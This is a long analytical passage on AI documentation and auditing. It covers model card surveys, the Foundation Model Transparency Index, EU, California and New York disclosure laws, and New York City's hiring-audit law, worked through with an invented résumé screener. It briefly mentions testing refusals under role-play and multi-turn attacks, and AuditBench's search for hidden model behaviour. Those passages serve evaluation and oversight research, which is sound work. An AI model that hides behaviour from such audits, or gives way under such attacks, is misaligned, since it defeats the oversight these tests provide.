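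Preparing data is another neglected job. A government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and which of them to combine. Ojewale and colleagues found no tools designed to help auditors manage or process data. At least one tool, Meerkat, is a partial exception. Stanford HAI's *AI Audit Challenge Finalists* describes it as an open-source library for images, video and long texts. It helps auditors calculate results for particular groups in such data, and its designers also wanted to let people who can't program take part.

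Tools are scarcest for the work that follows testing. Only two of the 435 tools help auditors communicate their results, both by visualising datasets. The researchers found no public registry of audit reports, so if the university researcher published her finding about the screener, an employer considering the product might never come across it.

Publication would not oblige the maker to respond either. In an earlier survey of audit practitioners, which Ojewale and colleagues cite, more than 65% said audited organisations had not committed to fixing problems within a set time. One of Ojewale and colleagues' interviewees argued that designing the consequences of an audit should be as important as designing the audit.

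Auditors may also need money for lawyers, a cost that better templates and scrapers would not remove. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with Ad Observer, a tool that collected data from volunteers. Other auditors feared that breaking a platform's terms of service could expose them to prosecution under US anti-hacking law. One journalist called the amount of legal work needed to launch a single tool "insane". Ojewale and colleagues suggest legal funds for auditors who face retaliation.

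Some of Mozilla's grantees did work on these neglected stages. Countering Tenant Screening planned to gather the experiences of renters whom landlords had turned away, which could reveal harms that no one had thought to test for. Ojewale and colleagues classify Gigbox as an advocacy tool because it helps gig workers organise as well as collect data. Both projects could qualify for a software grant because they involved building software. A tenants' union that wanted to hire a caseworker to take the same evidence to landlords and regulators would have needed other funding.

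## Can a document take the place of a test?

An employer that has read the résumé screener's model card might decide it doesn't need to test the product, because the maker has already tested it on 10,000 applications and written down the result. Reading the card takes minutes, while a new test could take weeks and require access that the employer doesn't have.

The argument against relying on the card is that developers choose what to report, readers can't check most of it from the page, and a result that is true of the developer's test may not hold in the reader's own setting. If this is right, the card may still be accurate, but the employer has no good way to tell whether it is, or whether it applies to the employer's own job applicants.

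### What developers leave out

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found in *What's documented in AI?* that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 (about 43%) had a model card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

Liang and colleagues used software to detect which sections each model card contained, and found that the cards were often incomplete. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. The researchers found performance figures in just 27% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, although some developers may have put their scores elsewhere on the card. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 47% had a section on evaluation and 39% had one on limitations.

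Just over three years later, nearly every popular open-weight model had a card. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, though its training data and code may remain secret.) Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026 for *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). They found cards for 498 (99.6%) and safety-specific content for 376 (75.2%).

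The 75.2% is probably too generous. It appears to come from a keyword search covering 12 categories of risk, and the keywords include ordinary words such as "capabilities", "environment" and "security". A developer who described a model's "reasoning capabilities" would get credit for mentioning both cybersecurity and the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards on depth as well as coverage. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2022, because the 2025 survey counted topics that a card mentioned only in passing. But both surveys found that developers write more about how they built a model than about what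 might go wrong with it.

Among Chae's 500 models, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance terms a card contained. Cards from the same developer tended to be similar, which suggests that company habits matter more than how many people depend on the model. Liang's top 100 models did have fuller cards than average, but that average included tens of thousands of models that hardly anyone used.

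### Why the Transparency Index fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the sources of their training data or the energy they used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100 for 13 companies. The average was 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

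Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several others harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, so changes in scores since the previous year don't by themselves show that AI companies became much more secretive. Two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place with 14 points. Companies also cooperated less. Of those the Stanford team contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, and the team had to gather the information on six companies itself.

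Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Seven of the nine companies that appeared in both editions lost points, although four of those seven lost fewer than ten, and the stricter indicators might explain these smaller losses.

The range of scores within 2025 is better evidence that companies choose how much to disclose. All 13 companies were scored on the same indicators, and IBM scored 95, satisfying six indicators that no other company did. Commercial secrecy may explain part of the gap between IBM and xAI, although IBM also has competitors.

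Readers can't tell from gaps like these whether the company is hiding bad results, never ran the test, or ran it but had no time to write it up.

Outsiders who use these documents in their work tend to suspect that companies disclose selectively. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people from law, regulation and civil society in 2023 and showed them completed examples. One participant noticed that Meta's system card for the Instagram feed described only some of the ranking rules, and suspected that Meta had picked harmless ones. Others thought companies would publish documents for their safest models and not for those that most needed scrutiny. These are informed opinions, and the study did not measure what companies do. The researchers worked at Microsoft at the time, and some people refused to take part for that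 reason, so the participants may have been friendlier to the industry than its critics in general.

### What a reader can check from the page

A reader can notice contradictory figures or a wrong licence on a model card, but checking how the model behaves is much harder. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections frequently rely on warnings such as "may generate harmful content", without naming a test, the failures it revealed or the conditions that caused them. The study gives no count of such warnings, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

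The proposed template shows what a checkable statement would include. A developer would report, for instance, how often the model refuses harmful requests when a user asks directly, disguises the request as role play, or leads up to it over several turns. They would also give the size of the test set, the date, and whether people or a language model judged the answers. For the screener, "scores are less reliable for people with long career breaks" would become "the model rejected 240 of the 300 applicants with long career breaks whom employers had invited".

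The second version is much more useful, and someone could prove it wrong. But the employer couldn't do so from the document alone, because it would need the 300 applications or new ones like them. Anyone with the skill and hardware can rerun the test on an open-weight model, but they are then no longer relying on the document.

Large companies publish many test results, but Wan and colleagues found that companies often said too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the results, and that only some let outsiders test models before release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so some scores may reflect memorised answers.

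Scoring the documents doesn't solve this problem. Mamirov and colleagues built software that searches the web for information on a model and has three language models vote on whether each topic is "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". It scored 50 models for less than $3 in total. Information on deceptive behaviour was worth up to 4 points per model, and the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 available points. The software is a cheap way to find missing topics, but as with Yang and colleagues' scoring system, false statements can earn full marks.

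Completeness scores also depend heavily on which questions are asked. xAI was among the companies that scored about 80% in the Atlas, but it scored 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index. The Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluation and critical risks, whereas the Index also covers matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. Both results could be fair, but an employer's impression of xAI would differ greatly depending on which one it saw. Neither score measures whether what xAI published is true.

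### When a true figure doesn't transfer

Suppose the employer knew that the screener's card was accurate in reporting that 31% of men and 30% of women passed at a cut-off of 70. The impact ratio would be 30 ÷ 31 = 0.97, far above the four-fifths threshold.

The employer gets many applications and sets its cut-off at 85. How many men and women pass then depends on how widely the scores are spread, which the card doesn't show. In this invented case, both groups' scores follow a bell curve. Men average 60 with a standard deviation of 20, and women average 61.6 with a standard deviation of 16.

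| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 31% | 30% | 0.97 |
| 85 | 10.6% | 7.2% | 0.68 |

Women have a higher average score than men, but fewer of them have very high scores. The model therefore passes men and women at nearly equal rates at the lower cut-off, but at the higher one it passes women at less than four-fifths of the men's rate, even though nothing the maker wrote is false.

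A better card could prevent this surprise. If the maker published pass rates at every cut-off, as Mitchell and colleagues suggested with their slider, the employer could look up the rates at 85. But the maker can't publish results for applicants it has never seen. An employer hiring nurses, or one whose job advertisement attracts mostly recent graduates, would need results from its own applicants or from people like them.

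This part of the argument is weakest when the two settings are alike. An employer that recruits American office workers, uses the same version of the screener and keeps the cut-off at 70 has some reason to expect similar pass rates, though it would still be trusting the maker's count.

### Whether cards change what people do

Defenders of documentation can reply that a model card doesn't have to replace a test to be worth having. If it makes people use models more carefully, it prevents some of the harm that a test would otherwise have found. There is little direct evidence that cards have this effect.

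In one of the few experiments on model cards, Liang and colleagues selected 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each to write. The researchers then compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

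They added the cards in two batches, a week apart in November 2022. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% in the control group. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving. With so few models, a surge of interest in two or three of them could have produced much of the difference. The experiment suggests that a card may attract users, but it doesn't establish how often.

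It provides no evidence that those users were safer. Downloads don't show whether anyone read the limitations, tested the model on their own data or decided against a risky use. A model might become more popular because the new card explained how to install it. A good card should also discourage some people from using the model. If a hospital read that the screener was built for office jobs and decided not to buy it, the card would have worked even though the maker lost a sale.

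In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd came closer to measuring what engineers notice. She gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberately included ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while using it to solve a task. Eleven also received a datasheet. They opened it and mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others.

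This is better evidence than downloads, because Boyd observed the engineers at work. But the study was small and its setting artificial, and an engineer who mentions a problem may still use the data. Boyd tested the effect of reading a datasheet, so the results don't show whether writing one makes a dataset's creators think harder, as Gebru and colleagues claimed.

In the screener's case, a datasheet might lead an engineer to ask who made the old interview decisions, which would give her a good reason to test whether the model had learned those people's prejudices. The datasheet would improve the testing, but the testing would still be necessary.

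### Results that outsiders can't produce themselves

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Online services already recognise known images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints. A classifier estimates whether an uncatalogued image is likely to be abusive.

Outsiders can hardly test a classifier for child sexual abuse images, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI trained and evaluated its classifier on restricted data from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI offers the classifier free, but only to approved organisations that can review flagged images and report them to the centre.

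*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes an unflattering result in the card. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, but 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. At those rates, it would miss about 387 of every 1,000 abuse images tagged as showing Black children, and 97 to 155 of every 1,000 for the other groups.

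Rodriguez and colleagues were likely to welcome this card, since they had called for such cards before and include Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal. Their reasons are still good. An organisation that knows about the gap can lower its detection threshold or send more images to human reviewers, and researchers know what needs fixing. The training method also matters. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some classifiers learn from real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator and can miss images in which the child's face isn't visible. A buyer who didn't know which method a supplier had used could easily misjudge what its classifier would catch.

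The card shows that developers sometimes publish results that make them look bad, since OpenAI could have reported a single average instead. But other developers of these classifiers don't publish cards, so nobody can say whether 61.3% is unusually bad or better than the alternatives, and OpenAI gets criticised because it disclosed the problem.

For most readers, the card takes the place of a test they could never run themselves. OpenAI still had to run that test, and outsiders have to trust that it did so properly. An average hospital or school has no way to check the 61.3% figure.

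The figures are also hard to apply to a live service. Suppose another classifier catches 85% of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. In a test set with 5,000 images of each kind, it flags 4,250 abusive images and five harmless ones, so 99.9% of its flags are correct. On a service where 100 of every ten million uploads are abusive, the same classifier, with the same error rates, flags 85 of them along with about 10,000 harmless images, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. OpenAI's card has a section on interpreting this percentage, known as precision, but each service has to find out how rare abuse images are among its own uploads.

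### What the disclosure laws require

So far, the argument has mostly concerned documents that companies publish voluntarily. A law could require every developer to cover the same topics and punish those who lie. The European Union, California and New York have each passed one that applies to the developers of large models:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
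| What developers must write | Technical documentation, including tests and their results; information for companies that build on the model; a copyright policy; a summary of the training content | A framework for managing catastrophic risk; a report with each new model | A safety framework; reports of safety incidents |
| Who can read it | Mainly regulators and companies that build on the model; the public gets the training summary | The public, with some redactions | The public for the framework; the state for incident reports |
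| Maximum penalty for false statements | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Must developers use outside evaluators? | Not under the Act itself, but signatories to the code of practice promise to, with exceptions | No, but large developers must disclose how far they did | No |
| Dates | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

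The EU rules in the table cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Chae and colleagues explain that providers can meet their documentation duties by following a code of practice, which includes a standard form meant to work like a model card. Free and open-source models are exempt from many of these duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

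Under Article 55, providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them and try to provoke failures, so EU legislators did not treat a document as enough for these models. Article 92 lets the European Commission run its own evaluations, appoint independent experts to do so and demand access to the model. Companies that have signed the code's safety chapter also promise to have qualified outsiders test their systemic-risk models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a suitable evaluator and can't find one.

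Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. A false statement in a published model card doesn't by itself trigger that fine.

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Chae and colleagues conclude that the law does not cover most open-weight models. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks and whether they use third parties to do so. For each new model, they must summarise the results of these assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, so a company that used none could comply by reporting that.

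SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its own framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Catastrophic risk roughly means an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a false figure for how many women pass a résumé screener would not count as a statement about catastrophic risk.

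New York's law largely follows California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general will be able to sue over missing reports or false statements, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will assess developers. An early version of the bill required annual independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

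None of the duties in the table would apply to the screener's maker. The EU classes recruitment software as high-risk and has separate rules for it, which take effect later. These rules require detailed technical documentation, but the maker usually carries out the conformity assessment itself.

### How far a penalty makes a document reliable

The laws do limit selective reporting. A large developer in California must now publish something about catastrophic risks when it releases a new frontier model. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher on the Transparency Index than those that hadn't, but this may be because companies that were already more open were more willing to sign. The Index also couldn't measure the effect of the penalties, because it came out before California's law took effect and before the Commission could fine anyone.

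A penalty gives a company a reason not to lie, provided someone might find out. California's $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. If a company had a one-in-20 chance of being caught in a single violation, the expected fine would be $50,000, far less than it might lose by delaying a major release. Damage to its reputation could cost it more than the fine. The EU's penalty of 3% of turnover is a much stronger deterrent, since it would come to €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

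A false report can sometimes be detected without a test. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations, and an engineer who saw the real results could expose the false ones. But when a false statement is about how a model behaves, investigators will usually need the original test records or a new test. The law makes a document more trustworthy partly because it creates a chance that someone will check the evidence behind it.

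Penalties may also make documents vaguer. One of Kawakami's interviewees said that companies' lawyers worry about liability if a company admits knowing of a harm. Critics could disprove a published refusal rate of 95%, so a company may prefer to write that its model "may generate harmful content", which nobody can prove false. A regulator could require specific figures, as Chae's template does, but none of the three laws sets a standard list of tests with fixed conditions for every model.

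Required disclosures can also leave people no better informed. Chae and colleagues acknowledge long-standing criticism that nutrition labels and privacy notices often do so, but they reply that model cards are for developers, who are better equipped to use them than ordinary consumers. That answer is reasonable for an engineer choosing a language model, but it doesn't help the applicant whom the screener rejected or a small employer with no technical staff.

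Most model cards today therefore report selectively, but not every document does, and the law can reduce selective reporting further by specifying what developers must cover. The public still can't check the claims. The Commission can check more of them because it can demand the records and test the model itself, though it is then no longer relying on the document alone.

The laws do little to help readers learn how a system will perform in their own setting. Even if a maker published all its results under oath, an employer with a cut-off of 85 would still need to know how that cut-off affects its own applicants.

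## Can a test take the place of a document?

An employer that uses a résumé screener with a cut-off of 85 can run it on its own applicants to learn how the cut-off affects them. Suppose the employer tests 1,000 recent applications for office jobs and finds that men and women pass at nearly the same rate. For this employer, that result is better evidence than anything on the maker's model card, so it may see no reason to read the card.

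The argument for reading a system's documentation has three premises. A tester needs to know what the system is for before she can judge a result. The result applies only to the version and setting she tested. Nobody can reliably work out some important facts from a system's behaviour, such as whether people agreed to the use of their data.

### What a good test result leaves open

Suppose a hospital runs the screener on nurses it already employs, and the screener rejects half of them. The model card helps the hospital judge whether the product is defective. According to the card, the maker built the screener to rank applicants for office jobs, so the hospital has found that it fails at a task the maker never said it could do. The same result would be a serious fault if the maker had advertised the screener for nursing.

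Discrimination law can serve as the standard instead of the maker's statement of purpose. Employers have to obey it whatever a card says, so the university researcher could judge her six-point gap between Black-sounding and White-sounding names against the law without knowing what the maker intended. The case for needing the maker's statement is stronger when the question is whether a product works, or who is to blame when it doesn't.

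The researcher's finding is also limited to whichever version of the screener scored her 2,000 applications. If she repeats the test a year later and finds a gap of two points, the maker may have improved the model, or the result may have varied by chance. Outsiders can sometimes detect that a model has changed, but they need the maker's version history to learn what changed and when.

The premise about consent is the hardest to dispute. If two companies trained identical résumé-scoring models on the same 200,000 applications, and only one had asked the applicants for permission, no test of the models' outputs could show which company asked. Testing can occasionally reveal part of the answer. If a language model recites an applicant's home address, her application was probably in its training data, but that doesn't show whether she agreed. A datasheet would state whether the applicants consented,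 but its author could lie, so a checker would need to see the consent forms.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a test but little information about it. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. It took effect in July 2023 and applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion.

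| Step | What the law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year | How much access the auditor gets |
| Calculation | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined | Whether to include groups that make up less than 2% of the data |
| Publication | The employer must post a summary on its website, including the date it first used the tool | The file format, the version number and the job the tool was used for |
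| Notice | The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool and which qualities the tool assesses | Whether to offer a human review, unless another law requires one |

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool selected women at half the rate of men could comply by publishing that result, although it might still face a case under other discrimination laws.

For a tool that selects people, auditors calculate the share of each group it selected. For a tool that gives scores, they calculate the share of each group that scored above the median, the score that divides all applicants into two halves.

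The screener gives scores, so its auditor would probably use the median. In the invented distributions from the previous section, men averaged 60 and women 61.6, but men's scores were more spread out. With equal numbers of each, the median is about 61, and 48% of men and 52% of women score above it, so men have the lower impact ratio, at 0.93. But at the employer's cut-off of 85, women pass at 0.68 times the men's rate. The employer could truthfully publish an audit in which women do slightly better than men, even though it passes women at a much lower rate.

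### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to find out how many employers had complied. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

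Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether these numbers reflect mass disobedience. If the students found no audit, the employer might not use any such tool. It may never have heard of the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that it prefers to keep private, or may have posted one where the students didn't look. A notice they didn't find may have gone to applicants by email or post. Some of these explanations are lawful and others aren't. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

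The main difficulty is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Suppose two employers use the same version of the screener. One automatically rejects everyone who scores below 85, so it has to publish an audit. At the other, recruiters read every résumé and give the score no more weight than experience or references, so it doesn't. A test of the screener would produce the same results for both, so an investigator needs a record of how each employer makes decisions to know which one the law covers.

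Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere.

The audits that employers did publish looked reassuring, since only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues counted were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed an audit with low ratios before the students began their search, though it may also have stopped using the tool.

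Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day for withholding it, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer more. The public audits may therefore be unusually favourable, and nobody can measure how much without knowing how many audits remain private.

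### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits*, a later study by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), found more audits and more low ratios. They collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, all those they knew of by early November 2024, though they thought they had probably missed some. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the 13 distinct reports in the Cornell study contained about 30 ratios each, and a single low ratio puts an audit in the 53%.

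The quality of the data varied widely. About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records, and the rest didn't make the source clear. For some of the test data, auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Auditors can't learn anything about the tool from such scores, since any gap between groups would be due to chance.

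Auditors may also pool records from several employers and many kinds of job, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which studies recommendations from the hiring software company pymetrics, argues for analysing each position separately because pooling can mislead. For example, if a tool recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall rates for men and women could still match.

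Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whose data they were looking at. Several employers had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and many of the results were identical. The identical results may have come from one shared analysis, but the reports didn't explain the overlap.

Basic facts were missing too. The researchers couldn't find the date of first use in 86% of the audits, although the law requires it. They couldn't find the job in 62%, but the law doesn't require that. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results. The researchers found 2024 successors to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, but without a version number, they couldn't tell whether a change in the ratios meant the tool had changed. The résumé researcher would face the same problem with her second test.

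The most common gap was in information about applicants. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and several audits had more applicants with missing information than without. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *s* selected applicants out of *n*, and *x* further applicants are of unknown background, the group's selection rate could lie anywhere between

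*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

The lower figure assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them. The higher one assumes that it selected them all.

Suppose an audit of the screener covers 1,000 men, of whom 310 passed, and 1,000 women, of whom 300 passed. The impact ratio is 0.97. Another 400 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women who failed, the women's rate would be 300 ÷ 1,400, or 21.4%, and the ratio would be 0.69. If 200 were women who failed and the men's rate stayed at 31%, the ratio would be 0.81. If the other 200 were men who passed, the men's rate would rise to 42.5% and the ratio would fall to 0.59.

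Across the audits that gave the necessary numbers, the published ratio could have been below 0.8 in 70% of cases under the extreme assumption. That fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that applicants whose race or sex was unknown were divided among groups in the same proportions as everyone else. The researchers accept that the extreme case is unlikely. Still, some companies drew confident conclusions from incomplete data. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked race or sex information for the vast majority of applicants.

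### How the city checked the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

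Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and carried out the ones with identical results that puzzled Gerchick and colleagues. The city has not confirmed the 17. Even so, missing documents can't explain the difference between one and 17, because both sets of officials had the same documents.

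The department found the 32 companies through publications from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, where some of Gerchick's team work. The department therefore reviewed only employers that had published something, and could not find any that used a tool without disclosing it.

Officials otherwise relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 information line to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. In June 2025, the department's commissioner had told the City Council that it had received few complaints, and that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and no new resources for the job (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most applicants don't know that a tool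 rejected them and those who do often can't get through.

Wright and colleagues had understood that the department had no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised to handle complaints better, review posted audits more closely and get more help from the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate all 17 potential problems.

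The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the city has given him more money and staff. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November notice from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, warns of more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

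Levine (2026) argued for clear limits on what companies may do, rather than more disclosure to consumers. The speech, *Remarks as Prepared*, was mainly about companies that use personal data to set prices and wages. Applied to hiring, the same approach might mean a minimum impact ratio, which Local Law 144 lacks.

### Which failures support the argument

It would be easy to cite all these problems as proof that tests need documents, but only some of them are about documents:

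| What went wrong | Kind of failure | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Some auditors used random scores | Testing | Real decisions or realistic applications |
| Auditors compared scores with the median | Testing, as the law specifies | Pass rates at the employer's own cut-off |
| Reports lacked the job, version or date of first use | Record-keeping | A required form with these entries |
| New audits replaced old ones | Record-keeping | A permanent public archive |
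| Complaints didn't reach the department | Enforcement | Better instructions and training |
| The city found one problem and the state at least 17 | Enforcement | Reviewers with technical knowledge |

A detailed model card would not have fixed an audit based on random scores. The law would have needed better enforcement just as much if it had required model cards instead of tests. The record-keeping failures most directly support the argument that a test can't replace a document, because researchers had the test results and still couldn't tell which product or job they described.

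Missing information on race and sex is harder to classify. An employer may have failed to ask for it, but applicants may also decline to answer, and a better test or form would not fully solve the problem of refusals.

### Faults that outsiders found without help

The audits under Local Law 144 are poor examples of testing, and independent researchers have done much better without any help from the developer. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. Existing collections of photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so the researchers assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled them by skin type.

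The services misclassified the gender of no more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but their error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%. Buolamwini and Gebru could establish this serious fault without a datasheet. They needed only photographs and the ability to send them to each service.

The companies also responded. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three had released new versions, and errors for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Services from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, but the contrast suggests that naming the companies made a difference. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) credits the two studies with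 showing that outside audits can change what vendors do, but notes that researchers usually build such audits by hand and run them only once.

Some journalists who investigate algorithms believe that inside access narrows what an auditor sees. A company that grants access can choose which records to show and attach conditions to their use. An auditor who spends weeks with its engineers may also start to ask the same questions they do, such as whether the model meets its accuracy target, and forget to ask whether anyone should use it. AuditBench provides some indirect support for this worry, because its AI investigator tended to explore less on its own when it had summaries from an earlier audit.

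Testing can be useful even without documentation. A tester can find a large gap in error rates even if the developer doesn't cooperate, and she may find faults that the developer never thought to record.

### What those tests could not establish

*Gender Shades* showed how often three services made mistakes on one set of photographs, but not why. The developers might have trained on too few photographs of darker-skinned women, chosen a poor model or set a threshold badly. The error rates also could not show whether the people in the training photographs had consented. If a company had reduced its errors by collecting millions more faces without permission, a repeat of the test would have shown only the improvement.

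In response to the follow-up, Amazon objected that Raji and Buolamwini had tested an outdated version of its service, and that labelling a face as male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is. Neither objection made the measured error rates false. But only records from Amazon or its customers, not more testing, could show which version customers had been using and for what.

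With only black-box access, the résumé researcher also can't tell what causes the six-point gap. With more access, she could skip the text extractor and give the text of each résumé directly to the model. If the gap disappeared, the extractor would be the likely cause. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that lawmakers consider requiring this kind of access for auditors in future laws, and note that a company could let auditors run any test through a remote connection without handing over the model.

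*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors should have access to a model's internal workings, and also to its code, training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. Much of this material is written records. Auditors could use it to examine how the developers built the system and to design tests for its likely weaknesses.

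Records help most with rare faults. Suppose the extractor fails on one résumé in 5,000 because of an unusual page layout. A tester who sends 2,000 randomly chosen résumés has a 67% chance of never encountering the problem. If the maker's list of known faults mentions the layout, she can test for the problem with a single résumé.

More access to a model doesn't guarantee better results. In AuditBench, the best black-box tools beat those that used the model's internal activity. But that experiment measured how well an investigator could find hidden behaviour. It didn't cover who had supplied the training data or what the developers meant the model to do, and records matter most for those questions.

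Records can also show what happens after a system produces its output. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) follows candidates through several stages of recruitment at a public employment agency, instead of testing one algorithm alone.

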